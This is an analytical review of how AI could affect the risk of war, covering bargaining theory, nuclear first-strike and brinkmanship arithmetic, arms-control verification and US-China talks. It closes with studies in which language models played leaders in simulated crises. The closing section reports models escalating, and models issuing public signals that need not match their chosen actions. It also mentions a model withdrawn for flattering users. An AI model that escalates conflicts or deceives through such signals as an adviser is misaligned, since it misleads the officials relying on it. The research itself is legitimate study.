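Unlike most of this literature, Brundage offers observations as well as deductions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. In 2023 companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to test one. Better procedures might explain some of the change, but companies also released models with faults they could easily have found. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. These observations are good evidence that competition makes companies less careful, but only indirect evidence about governments, which have more to lose from a war than a company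 has from a faulty product.

Bargaining theory partly supports each of them. As Kreps says, faster development shortens the time in which states have to guess at each other's strength, which eases the information problem. But it also turns a gradual shift in power into a sudden one, which worsens the commitment problem, so openness alone would not make a fast race safe.

Kreps's argument also depends on rivals being able to watch each other's progress. Kreps assumes moderate openness but acknowledges that a state that reveals its work could lose out to one that doesn't. The collection's editors ask whether competition would make openness less likely, and the incentives suggest it would.

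Shared forecasts have limited value for a similar reason. Simulating a crisis would require knowing how much each government was willing to suffer, and each would gain by exaggerating. AGI could help more where governments honestly disagree about how well a weapon would work, since nobody has to reveal a secret to correct that kind of mistake.

Evidence from the early Cold War is also inconclusive. The United States and the Soviet Union were uncertain about each other, but the Soviet nuclear force was also growing quickly, so a shift in power could have contributed to the same crises. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. AI has since progressed much faster than that assumption suggests, so the choice may now be between a fast race with openness and one without it.

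### Why AI strength is hard to observe

Foreign governments can see some of what goes into AI. Data centres are large, use a lot of electricity and contain chips from only a few manufacturers. Brundage thinks outsiders can already make informed estimates of how much computing power a company or country has. But they may not know who is using it, since a company can rent a data centre in another country. They also can't tell whether the chips are serving customers or training a new model, or how efficient the training methods are. Two states with identical data centres could have AI of very different quality.

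A company may be able to build stronger AI than its released models suggest, because it can keep its best model for its own use. In 2023, some companies held finished models back for many months. A foreign government that judged American AI by the products on sale could therefore underestimate it. Vaynman and Volpe assumed in 2025 that commercial incentives would keep breakthroughs public, but a company might keep a breakthrough secret if it could gain more by using the model itself than by selling it.

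A government can also spy. IAPS expects China to follow American AI closely and thinks American companies are not secure enough to prevent it. Two incidents described by Brundage lend some support to this view. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and in 2024 American prosecutors accused a Chinese citizen of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. Weak security may therefore reduce the risk of a war caused by secrets. Its effect on the risk of preventive war is less clear, because a spy might discover that the rival is ahead.

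Some of the uncertainty would remain even if companies hid nothing. Developers often don't know what a new model can do until they test it, and nobody knows how much a given improvement would add to a country's military power. Fearon set aside this kind of honest disagreement about untested weapons as bounded rationality, but for AI it may be more important than secrecy.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a possible conflict between AI systems and people, and argues that both main causes of war would be especially serious there. People would struggle to measure an AI's abilities or understand its reasoning, and those abilities could jump so quickly that neither side could rely on an earlier agreement. Goldstein's suggestions include measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they improve. The argument is purely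 deductive and applies only if AI systems have lasting aims of their own and can bargain over them.

### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller sorts the ways to avert a rival's attack on a country's AI projects into three strategies. The first is to protect the projects by hiding or hardening data centres, spreading work over many sites or, more dangerously, striking the rival first. Protection lowers the chance that an attack will succeed. The second is to threaten retaliation, which increases the harm the rival expects to suffer if it attacks. The third is to reassure the rival or reward it for peace. Reassurance reduces what the rival expects to lose by waiting.

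Protection is expensive, and defenders have to pay for it in advance. They also have to guard many targets, including power lines, chip factories and researchers, while the attacker can pick the weakest. Mueller adds that defence deters an attack only if attacking costs something. For example, if a cyberattack costs 0.01 and could prevent a loss of 1, it is worth trying even with a 2% chance of success.

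To deter an attack by threatening retaliation, a government must be able to tell whom to punish. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a hacker might hope to stay hidden. The covert attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop are therefore the hardest to deter. Threatening to retaliate against the attacker's AI projects may not be enough either, because a state that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own projects if it can do equal damage to the leader's.

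Reassurance matters because a state compares war with the peace it expects, as Mueller notes of Japan in 1941. The United States and China could reassure each other by sharing some technology or being more open about their plans, and they held talks about AI in 2026. But a government's reputation changes slowly, and its rivals will judge it more by its actions than its statements.

The strategies can also conflict, because a state can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states agree not to fortify their largest data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient to disruption and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever wins the race.

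Bargaining theory suggests that resilience is safer once it is in place, because an attack would then achieve little. But a rival that sees the defences being built might attack before they are finished. American AI is spread over many companies and sites, which reduces this danger because there is no single project to destroy. Mueller also recommends better methods for tracing attacks, which would make threats of retaliation more believable without threatening anyone who doesn't attack.

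### Demonstrating restraint

Patell and Guest focus on how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In most models of costly signals, a state spends resources to show that it is willing to fight, but here the United States would have to show that it is unwilling to, even after fighting had become easy.

They identify two problems. The first is the power shift. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might be trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. The second, which they call the type shift, is that a government's intentions can change. The next president may be more aggressive, or the same officials may become more aggressive as they get closer to dominance.

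Their formal model shows why the United States can't prove its restraint by spending money now. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 20, and dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to convince China that it was harmless and so avoid the war. But an aggressive government would pay up to 120, because avoiding the war would also preserve its chance to dominate later. China therefore can't infer restraint from the payment.

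A penalty that the United States would face only if it broke its promise can make the promise credible. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive government has no reason to break its promise, so China can rely on the promise without knowing which kind of government it faces. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might have no way to do so.

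The type shift sets a limit on how much risk China will accept. In the model, a preventive war always works. If China's loss would be 20 from such a war and 100 from being trampled, China keeps the peace only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is at most 20%. If China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it keeps the peace only if it thinks the United States is at least 80% likely to show restraint.

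Patell and Guest think reassurance is more promising when China is less certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use the advantage to trample others. Suppose China thinks the first two are each 50% likely and the third is 90% likely. The chance that all three are true is then 22.5%, enough to justify an attack. If American policy reduces the 90% to 70%, that chance falls to 17.5%, and China does better to wait. A modest improvement in trust can therefore prevent a war, but only when China is close to the threshold for attacking.

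Some of their proposals need no new technology. The United States could give Congress more control over the use of force, including covert action, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how developers want their models to behave. Each would make it a little harder to violate that sovereignty, but a determined government could reverse most of them.

Patell and Guest also describe stronger measures, which they consider speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or systems that disable its own data centres if it strikes first. These measures would come closer to the penalty the model requires. But other countries would have to verify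 that the United States had no secret weapons or data centres without such limits, and an enemy might trick the sensors. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such measures today, and are not sure it should.

### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Most of these remedies require states to check what their rivals are doing with AI. Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses look almost the same and both are spread throughout the economy. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces, but inspectors of an advanced AI model might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how the country uses it, which would expose commercial and military secrets. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between transparency and security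 in earlier arms control.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect a project's code on site and report only whether the project complied, so that foreign officials would see nothing else. Such an AI would be a version of the neutral monitor that Coe and Vaynman imagined. Both sides would still need to trust it, and each might suspect the other of tampering with it. Brundage proposes a less intrusive check, in which countries account for how they use all but a small amount of their computing power. This could work for the largest training projects, which need a great many chips, but not for smaller uses of AI.

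Vaynman and Volpe think AI will also make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so it can look like an automated cargo ship. A network of drones that monitors crops could become a military one with new software. They cite the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which armies quickly turned commercial drones into weapons, but the faster conversions they expect from AI are a forecast.

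They also find that governments can make a technology easier to recognise. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. Both countries later put the missiles in remote underground silos so that they could survive an attack, and kept the space rockets above ground so that they could carry heavier loads. This made the two easy to tell apart, though nobody had planned it for arms control.

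Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry a digital mark or run on separate hardware. Countries outside the cartel would have to accept the same rules to buy advanced systems. Companies have joined similar schemes when doing so was in their financial interest. American chemical firms, for example, supported the treaty against chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

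The proposal has the most promise for drones, ships and missiles that use AI, and does much less about a race for dominance. Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel could fail if the first state to reach AGI gained a massive advantage, or if a member could gain a great deal by cheating briefly. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a preventive attack in those circumstances. A state that expected to win the race would also have little reason to label its most important system as a weapon.

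## AI and the stability of nuclear crises

A state that won the race to AGI would still face rivals with nuclear weapons, and Fearon expects those weapons to limit the advantage of even a large lead. In his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he agrees with Schelling that nuclear weapons changed politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half South Korea's population. Before nuclear weapons, it would have needed a powerful ally to deter a major power from invading. Now it can do so alone, even though the United States has thousands more warheads.

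Nuclear powers still have disputes, however, and they still have to settle them somehow.

### A contest in running risks

A threat to start a nuclear war deliberately is hard to believe, because the state making it would lose its own cities too. Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A state can put its forces on alert, or fight a small battle near the enemy's forces, and so create some risk of a nuclear war that nobody decided to start. It then waits for the other side to back down, a strategy called brinkmanship. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which states bid by taking risks.

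Suppose A and B both claim an island, worth 1 to A and 2 to B, and a nuclear war would leave either of them 20 worse off than giving up the island. Even if A is sure that B will eventually give way, standing firm is worthwhile only if the risk of war, r, is small enough that

(1 − r) × 1 > r × 20.

A's limit is therefore about 4.8%, and B's is about 9.1% because B values the island more. If both know these limits, A concedes at once and neither side runs any risk. AI that doubles the strength of A's army doesn't help A in this contest unless it also changes one of the numbers used to calculate these limits.

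The danger comes when the limits are secret, because each side may then hold on, hoping the other will give way first, and the risk of war grows while they wait. Fey and Ramsay called doubt about resolve relatively benign because an arbitrator could propose a deal that didn't depend on how resolved each side was. States in a nuclear crisis usually have no such arbitrator, and they test each other's resolve by running a risk that neither fully controls.

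In later work, Powell objects that standard accounts of brinkmanship largely assume away military strength. Leaders in some crises seem to have faced a trade-off because using more force brought more power to bear but also raised the risk of nuclear escalation. In Powell's model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. By this reasoning, AI could matter in a nuclear crisis if it let a challenger win a local battle without adding much to the nuclear risk.

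Brinkmanship also makes it hard to recommend stability without qualification, because a rival could safely ignore an alert if nothing could go wrong. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's ideas, observes that Schelling and the American government wanted both stability and the ability to coerce, although the two often conflict.

### When attacking first looks sensible

Instead of running risks, A might try to destroy B's nuclear forces in a surprise attack. Suppose A would gain a stake worth 1 from the attack but lose 20 if B retaliated with its surviving weapons. If q is the chance of retaliation, the attack's expected value is 1 − 20q. An unprovoked attack therefore makes sense only if the chance of retaliation is below 5%.

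The calculation changes if A expects B to attack. Suppose being attacked would also give A a payoff of −20. With a 30% chance of retaliation, striking first is worth 1 − 6, or −5. Waiting is worth −20 multiplied by the chance that B attacks. A therefore does better to strike first if it thinks B is more than 25% likely to attack. More generally, if the chance of retaliation is q, A strikes first if it thinks the chance that B attacks is greater than q − 0.05.

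A secure second strike, meaning forces that can retaliate even after a surprise attack, removes most of the benefit of striking first. If the chance of retaliation is 90%, A prefers to strike first only if it is more than 85% sure that an attack is coming. This is the general first-strike condition with a very high cost of war.

The example separates two worries about AI that people often conflate: that it could encourage a planned attack, and that it could encourage a desperate one. Suppose AI helps A find B's weapons, and the chance of retaliation falls from 90% to 30%. A planned attack is still a very bad idea, since 30% is far above 5%. But the level of fear needed to justify a desperate attack has fallen from 85% to 25%. Showing that AI can't guarantee a disarming strike is therefore a good answer to the worry about planned attacks, but not to the worry about desperate ones.

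### Fear that feeds on itself

If A might strike because it fears B, then B has a reason to fear A, which gives A more reason to fear B. Schelling illustrates this with an armed homeowner who meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

Schelling (1980) asked whether this spiral could trap two rational players in the chapter *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, first issued as a paper in 1958. In his game, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being attacked −0.5. Neither side wants war, but each has some known chance of attacking anyway, through irrationality or accident.

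If that chance is 20% for each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If the chance is above 50% for either side, the other side attacks in self-defence, and the first side attacks too because it can foresee this. Schelling found that the likelihood of war either stays at the original risk or becomes a certainty, with no gradual increase from each side's fear of the other's fear.

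Schelling could produce the spiral only by dropping the assumption that the players calculate. In his second model, the players are nervous, and each becomes more likely to attack as the other becomes more likely to. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 2% plus half the chance it sees of the other attacking. Both chances then settle at 4%. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, both settle at 20%. If each side fully matches any increase in the other's chance, the spiral has no natural stopping point.

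Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces the second model to Schelling's early work as an economist in the 1940s, when he built models of national income in which one change sets off others that die away if the system is stable. False alarms were also in the news while he worked on the paper. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister cited a press report that American bombers had taken off after radar operators mistook meteorites and other objects for an attack. Wilson argues that other strategists later attached Schelling's idea of stability to policies they already favoured, such as protecting bombers and missiles. If Wilson is right, a crisis could be unstable even between states with well-protected weapons, because stability also depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other's alarm. Two automated warning systems that each raised their alert level in response to the other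 would fit the nervous model quite well.

Schelling also concluded from the first model that a state worried about its rival's fears may gain by paying to improve the rival's warning system, or by visibly weakening its own ability to launch a surprise attack. He compared the two states to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

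Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, objects that this line of thought focuses too narrowly on the advantage of striking first. He identifies four general conditions under which a crisis is completely stable despite this advantage. Powell's (2009) book chapter, *Stability and the lack of control*, considers crises among any number of nuclear powers. A crisis among M powers is completely stable if each would strike first only if it thought the probability of war was greater than (M − 1)/M.

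For two powers, the threshold is one half. Roughly, this is because only one state can strike first, so their chances of going first can't both be above 50%. At least one state therefore lacks a good enough reason to strike, and waits. The other then has no attack to fear, so it waits too.

In the example, a threshold above one half requires a chance of retaliation above 55%. Two rivals can therefore be safe even when retaliation is far from certain, if Powell's other conditions hold. With the chance of retaliation at 30% and the threshold at 25%, the result does not guarantee their safety. Three powers need a threshold of two-thirds, and so a chance of retaliation of about 72%, which is a concern if a crisis is likely to involve the United States, Russia and China together.

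The example also leaves out the option of backing down. Giving up a stake worth 1 is much better for A than an attack worth −5, and if B would attack only out of fear, A's retreat removes B's reason to attack. A frightened government will therefore usually have a better option than starting a nuclear war, unless it thinks the attack is coming whatever it concedes.

### Whether AI could find the weapons

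AI has many military uses, and CNAS (2021) notes that any of them could make relations between states more or less stable. Using AI to search for hidden weapons has the most direct effect on first strikes, because it could lower the chance of retaliation.

Fearon doubts that AI could lower the expected retaliation far enough for a planned attack. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers that might already be in the air, and buried stores of weapons at nearly the same time, which would require thousands of separate steps to go right.

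The arithmetic supports him. If B has ten submarines and A has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each, A has only a 60% chance of sinking all ten and so faces a 40% chance of retaliation. To reduce that to 5%, A would need a success rate of about 99.5% per submarine, and this ignores B's land-based weapons.

This calculation assumes that each submarine's chance of being found is independent of the others', which may overstate B's chance of retaliating. A new kind of sensor might reveal all of them or none. If it had a 70% chance of working, the chance of retaliation would be 30% whether B had ten submarines or a hundred. B is therefore safer if it also has missiles on trucks and bombers in the air, which the same sensor would not find.

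Fearon's argument about testing seems to me stronger than the argument about numbers, though nobody can check the estimate involved.

A leader planning a first strike would need to know that the chance of retaliation was under 5%, and nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's entire nuclear force. AI could run better simulations, but only a real war would show whether the simulations' assumptions were right.

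Fearon draws on the work of Edward Geist, who goes further than Fearon in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. To locate the defender's weapons, an attacker has to combine readings from many sensors into one picture. Geist argues that this problem is computationally intractable, so even a vastly better computer could not solve it. This claim is harder to accept than Fearon's general point, because computers often find good approximate answers to problems they can't solve exactly. Geist also argues that defenders can make the search harder by adding decoys, and that argument doesn't depend on the problem being intractable.

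Defenders can also change where they keep their weapons and how they deliver them. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the enemy's submarine hunters. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Near-perfect missile defences would push states towards other ways of delivering nuclear weapons, such as smuggling small nuclear bombs into an enemy's cities in advance.

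These countermeasures could preserve a state's ability to retaliate, but some of them are dangerous. Somebody might find, steal or accidentally set off a bomb hidden in a foreign city. Fearon suggests that a state worried about hackers could program its missiles before launch and then cut off contact, though he admits that this would be dangerous. Protecting a second strike in these ways reduces a rival's temptation to attack but increases the risk of an accident.

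OpenAI's researchers are less confident that submarines will stay hidden. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026) describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. The last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have been deployed, but undersea sensing would already be fifty years ahead of what planners expected by the end of that submarine's service life.

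This is an illustration, and Pruet and colleagues say they avoid predictions, but they give a physical reason to take it seriously. Superconductors can detect the faint magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, but they need extreme cold, which makes them hard to use at sea. Researchers are using AI to look for materials that work at higher temperatures, though Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough as of February 2026.

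In the illustration, AI speeds up only the search. It could also speed up work on quieter submarines and better decoys, and Pruet and colleagues list coatings that hide ships and aircraft among the advances that might upset deterrence. But a navy needs decades to replace its submarines, while a rival might install new sensors much sooner. Even if Fearon is right that defenders eventually restore their second-strike capability, several dangerous years could pass before they do.

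Even in those years, Fearon thinks a premeditated attack is unlikely. He considers it more likely that two states in an intense crisis would each fear that the other was about to strike. Mueller's point about perception also applies here, since a state's false belief that a rival can find its submarines is enough to cause that fear.

### Hidden access to nuclear command

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), by Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, examines attempts to disable the systems that control nuclear weapons rather than the weapons themselves. Nuclear deterrence works best when each side can see what the other could do. But an attacker that revealed its access to an opponent's nuclear command systems would soon lose that access, so it can't use it to win concessions.

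In the dispute over the island, A would accept a risk of war of up to 4.8%. Suppose A secretly gains access to B's command network and believes this would reduce its losses in a nuclear war from 20 to 5. Its limit rises to about 17%, well above B's 9.1%. If B knew, it would give way immediately. But B still expects A to back down before the risk reaches 5%, so it stands firm, and the risk passes 5% before B has any reason to doubt its estimate. Because A's access is secret, a crisis that would have ended at once could now lead to nuclear war.

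The situation would be worse if A were wrong about its access. B may have repaired the flaw without knowing that anyone was using it, in which case A has accepted a 17% risk that it believed was lower.

Fearon thinks states can protect these systems, mainly by keeping them off other networks, but also by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. Even a successful cyberattack on command systems would have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He adds that if both sides suspect hackers have got into their networks, each will be less confident in any complicated operation, which could make war slightly less likely.

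That may well hold for a state deciding whether to start a war, but it is less reassuring when a state thinks it is under attack. A government that doubts it will still control its missiles in an hour has a reason to use them now, or to let local commanders decide whether to launch.

Johnson describes a "false flag" operation, in which a third party breaks into a state's nuclear command system and makes the intrusion look like the work of a rival state. The victim may mistake it for the start of a first strike. AI that makes hacking easier would enable more groups to try this, including some that neither government could deter.

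### Satellites that serve two purposes

A conventional attack on command systems can also look like the start of a nuclear one. James Acton points out in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that states increasingly use the same satellites, radars and communications for both nuclear and conventional operations. For example, American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear missiles but also help defend against conventional ones, so an enemy might attack them just to get its conventional missiles through.

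An attack on the satellites should alarm Washington less if an enemy with no nuclear plans would also be likely to attack them. Suppose that in a conventional war the chance of a coming nuclear attack is 2%, and that an enemy planning one would hit the satellites first 90% of the time. If the satellites served only nuclear forces, an enemy with no nuclear plans might hit them 2% of the time, and an attack on them would imply a 48% chance that a nuclear strike was coming. If they also served conventional forces, such an enemy might hit them 60% of the time, and an attack would imply only a 3% chance.

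Sharing therefore makes attacks on the satellites much more common, but each attack is weaker evidence of a nuclear strike, so a government that reasoned carefully would be less alarmed by any one of them. Acton's worry is still serious, because a government under bombardment may not reason carefully and has lost the satellites it would have used to check for a nuclear strike.

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a crisis game that included such attacks. The 29 players, each with at least ten years in national security, acted as the government of a fictional nuclear power. By the third round, their rival had struck intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and air bases with conventional weapons. CSIS warns that states which attack each other's networks must avoid blinding an adversary so completely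 that they trigger an automatic nuclear response. To avoid this, they would need to know what each part of the network does, which a rival has good reasons to keep secret.

### Machines that retaliate by themselves

In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz considers whether a state could deliberately use autonomous weapons to commit itself to retaliating. If a machine will retaliate whatever the leaders want at the time, a rival can't hope that they will lose their nerve. The Soviet Union developed a system known as the "dead hand" to launch its nuclear weapons quickly after an attack.

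In the first-strike example, suppose automation raises the chance of retaliation from 30% to 90%. The rival then prefers to strike only if it is at least 85% sure of an attack, up from 25%, so both sides are safer from a panicked decision. But if the system has a 1% chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, each side's expected loss from such a launch is 0.2, a fifth of the dispute's value.

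The benefit also depends on the rival believing that the state has handed control to a machine. The rival can't inspect the software, and the state could easily be bluffing. If the rival doesn't believe it, the state bears the risk of an accident without gaining any extra deterrence.

Horowitz also worries that the speed of autonomous weapons could encourage states to strike first. This concern applies even if nobody automates nuclear weapons, because fast conventional attacks could threaten nuclear forces too.

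### AI advice to leaders

Most governments are more likely to ask AI for advice than to let it launch missiles. *Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) distinguishes two ways that existing AI could lead a state into war. Automated defences might start the fighting, for instance when two uncrewed vehicles meet at sea, or leaders might act on AI predictions and recommendations. Erskine and Miller consider it inevitable that AI will be used more directly in decisions about war, and report that contractors working with American special forces have already tested systems that try to predict attacks.

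Erskine and Miller worry mainly that leaders will defer too readily to AI. People tend to trust and follow a computer's output, a habit known as automation bias, which Erskine and Miller think gets worse when the machine converses like a person. Leaders may then feel that the machine shares the responsibility. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or peril?*, similarly argues that AI in decision support could change armed forces' calculations about violence and thus their threshold for using force.

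Deferring to a warning system would be dangerous even if the system were very good. Suppose it detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Suppose also that the chance of a nuclear attack is one in ten thousand on a day of mild tension, which is far higher than on an ordinary day. If the alarm sounds on that tense day, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9%. This is well below the 25% that would justify a strike in the first-strike example, but a leader who hears that the system is 99% accurate may think the chance of a real attack is 99%.

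The same alarm is more likely to be right in a severe crisis. If the chance of an attack that day is one in a thousand before the alarm, it is about 50% afterward. So the leader can't use a fixed rule for when to trust the machine, and has to judge how likely an attack was before the alarm. The machine may be no better at this than the leader, because it has no record of past nuclear wars to learn from.

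Erskine and Miller also argue that language models only imitate reasoning. Much of their case holds even if that is wrong, because although better models would deserve more trust on average, leaders would have even fewer occasions to practise disagreeing with them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, likewise predicts that psychology and organisational habits will matter more for nuclear risk than the technology.

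The CSIS games provide some evidence to the contrary. CSIS told one group of players how far their rival had adopted AI and did not tell the other group. The two groups' first responses to the crisis did not differ significantly. More than 60% of each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures, and nobody relied on military force alone. CSIS concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own".

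The games can't support so broad a conclusion. With about fifteen players in each group, they would probably have missed even a difference between 30% and 60% in how many chose some response. They also varied only what players knew about the rival's AI. Nobody had to decide whether to believe a machine that said missiles were on the way. (Researchers have also had language models play the leaders in simulated crises, which tests the machines' choices rather than people's use of their advice.)

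The players' discussions are more informative than the statistics. Players who were uncertain about the rival's AI worried that it would misread their reconnaissance flights, and they tried harder to talk to the other government. This uncertainty made them more careful, at least in the opening round, when they still had time to talk.

### Knowing what a crisis is worth

AI might also help governments understand their own interests. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (September 2026), Sorokin and Winter present a relevant model, although it is about information in general. Two sides escalate until one concedes or a disaster occurs at a point that neither can predict. Each side has only a private estimate of what winning would be worth to it. Sorokin and Winter ask what happens if both estimates become more accurate without becoming higher on average.

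Better information provably makes peace more likely if the two sides start out alike and their stakes are independent. Some governments learn that they care less than they thought and concede sooner, while others learn that they care more and hold out longer. The first effect is stronger because one concession is enough to end the crisis.

Their equations show roughly how large the effect is. Suppose a nuclear war is 20 units worse than conceding, and winning is worth anything from 0 to 1 unit, with every value equally likely. If each side knows only the average, 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 1.2%. If each side knows what winning is worth to it, the chance falls to about 0.8%. Higher stakes raise the risk. If winning is worth anything from 0 to 2 units, and each side knows its own value, the chance of disaster is about 1.6%.

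AI could therefore help if it made both governments better at judging what they stood to gain, and do harm if it raised the stakes, as a race for dominance might. Raising the stakes has the larger effect in this example. A small improvement in only one government's judgment has half the effect of the same improvement in both if the two start out alike, and can make peace less likely if they start out unequal.

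The model leaves out much that matters in a real crisis. Neither side can offer a compromise or strike first. The model also leaves out spying, because the information in question is about a government's own stakes. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI may one day infer from other evidence what a foreign cabinet said in private. In the island example, that would help if it showed A that B was more determined. But Pruet and colleagues also warn that a state that understands its rival better may become confident enough to attack.

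### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China discussed some of these dangers in 2026. After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks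 included that agreement.

Outsiders can check whether the dialogue takes place, and each government can find out whether the other answers the incident channel. A promise to keep humans involved in launch decisions is harder to verify. Satellite images can't show whether an officer has to approve a launch, and an officer who approves whatever the machine recommends would technically keep the promise without adding much protection. To verify the promise, inspectors would have to study how each side commands its nuclear forces, which both governments would be very unlikely to allow. This is an extreme case of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

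A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons may not need much verification. Leaders have their own reasons to keep that control, and a state that built an automatic system for deterrence would want its rivals to know about it, since a secret system would deter nobody. States would be more tempted to break a similar promise about conventional defence, because a machine with faster reactions than a person's can win a battle whether or not the enemy knows about it.

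The incident channel could be useful sooner. If China's warning satellites failed during a crisis, Beijing could ask whether the United States had caused the failure. An American denial would prove little by itself, since an attacker would deny responsibility too. But if the cause was a technical fault or a hack by a third party, both governments would want to establish that quickly, and American engineers might have evidence that Beijing could check.

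## Language models playing simulated crises

American national security agencies have begun to use language models, and developers are building versions to help senior officials plan for crises. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, expect this use to grow. Theirs is one of several teams that have put models in charge of countries in simulated crises to see whether the models escalate. The results are evidence of how particular models handle threats, signals and commitments under particular rules. They bear on war only where leaders take advice from such models or come to reason like them. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so models are more likely to affect war through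 the advice they give.

### The first simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated a 14-day crisis among eight countries. In each run, one of five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 or Llama 2) played all eight. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, which ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the two weeks, and nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base, the only model without reinforcement learning from human feedback, escalated most. In this type of training, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. The result suggests that such training reduces escalation, but the evidence is weak because only one model lacked it.

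Elbaum and Panter reran the version of the game that starts without a crisis, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They changed either the model's instructions or its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. They ran each version ten times.

| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
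| Fifty words of advice drawn from research on escalation | 8% |
| Instruction to plan how to balance aims against risk | 28% |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 57% |

The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks, although the original version had produced only about six across all ten runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models are premature.

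The experiment shows that a user can easily change how a model behaves. It is less clear that one government could get the same benefit, because all eight countries received the calming instruction and so each also faced seven calmer neighbours. A real government can't write the instructions for its rival's adviser. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims. In bargaining theory, a state that always backs down invites larger demands, and something like this happened to one of the models in a later study.

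### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play games in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. One country had more nuclear warheads and the other had a much larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

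Each turn had three stages. The model assessed the situation, including how honest its opponent had been, and then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it wrote a public signal of what it would do and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Payne recorded each stage separately, so we can compare what a model announced, what it did and what it wrote in private. Payne acknowledges that the private text may not have produced the choice, but we can measure the gap between signal and action either way.

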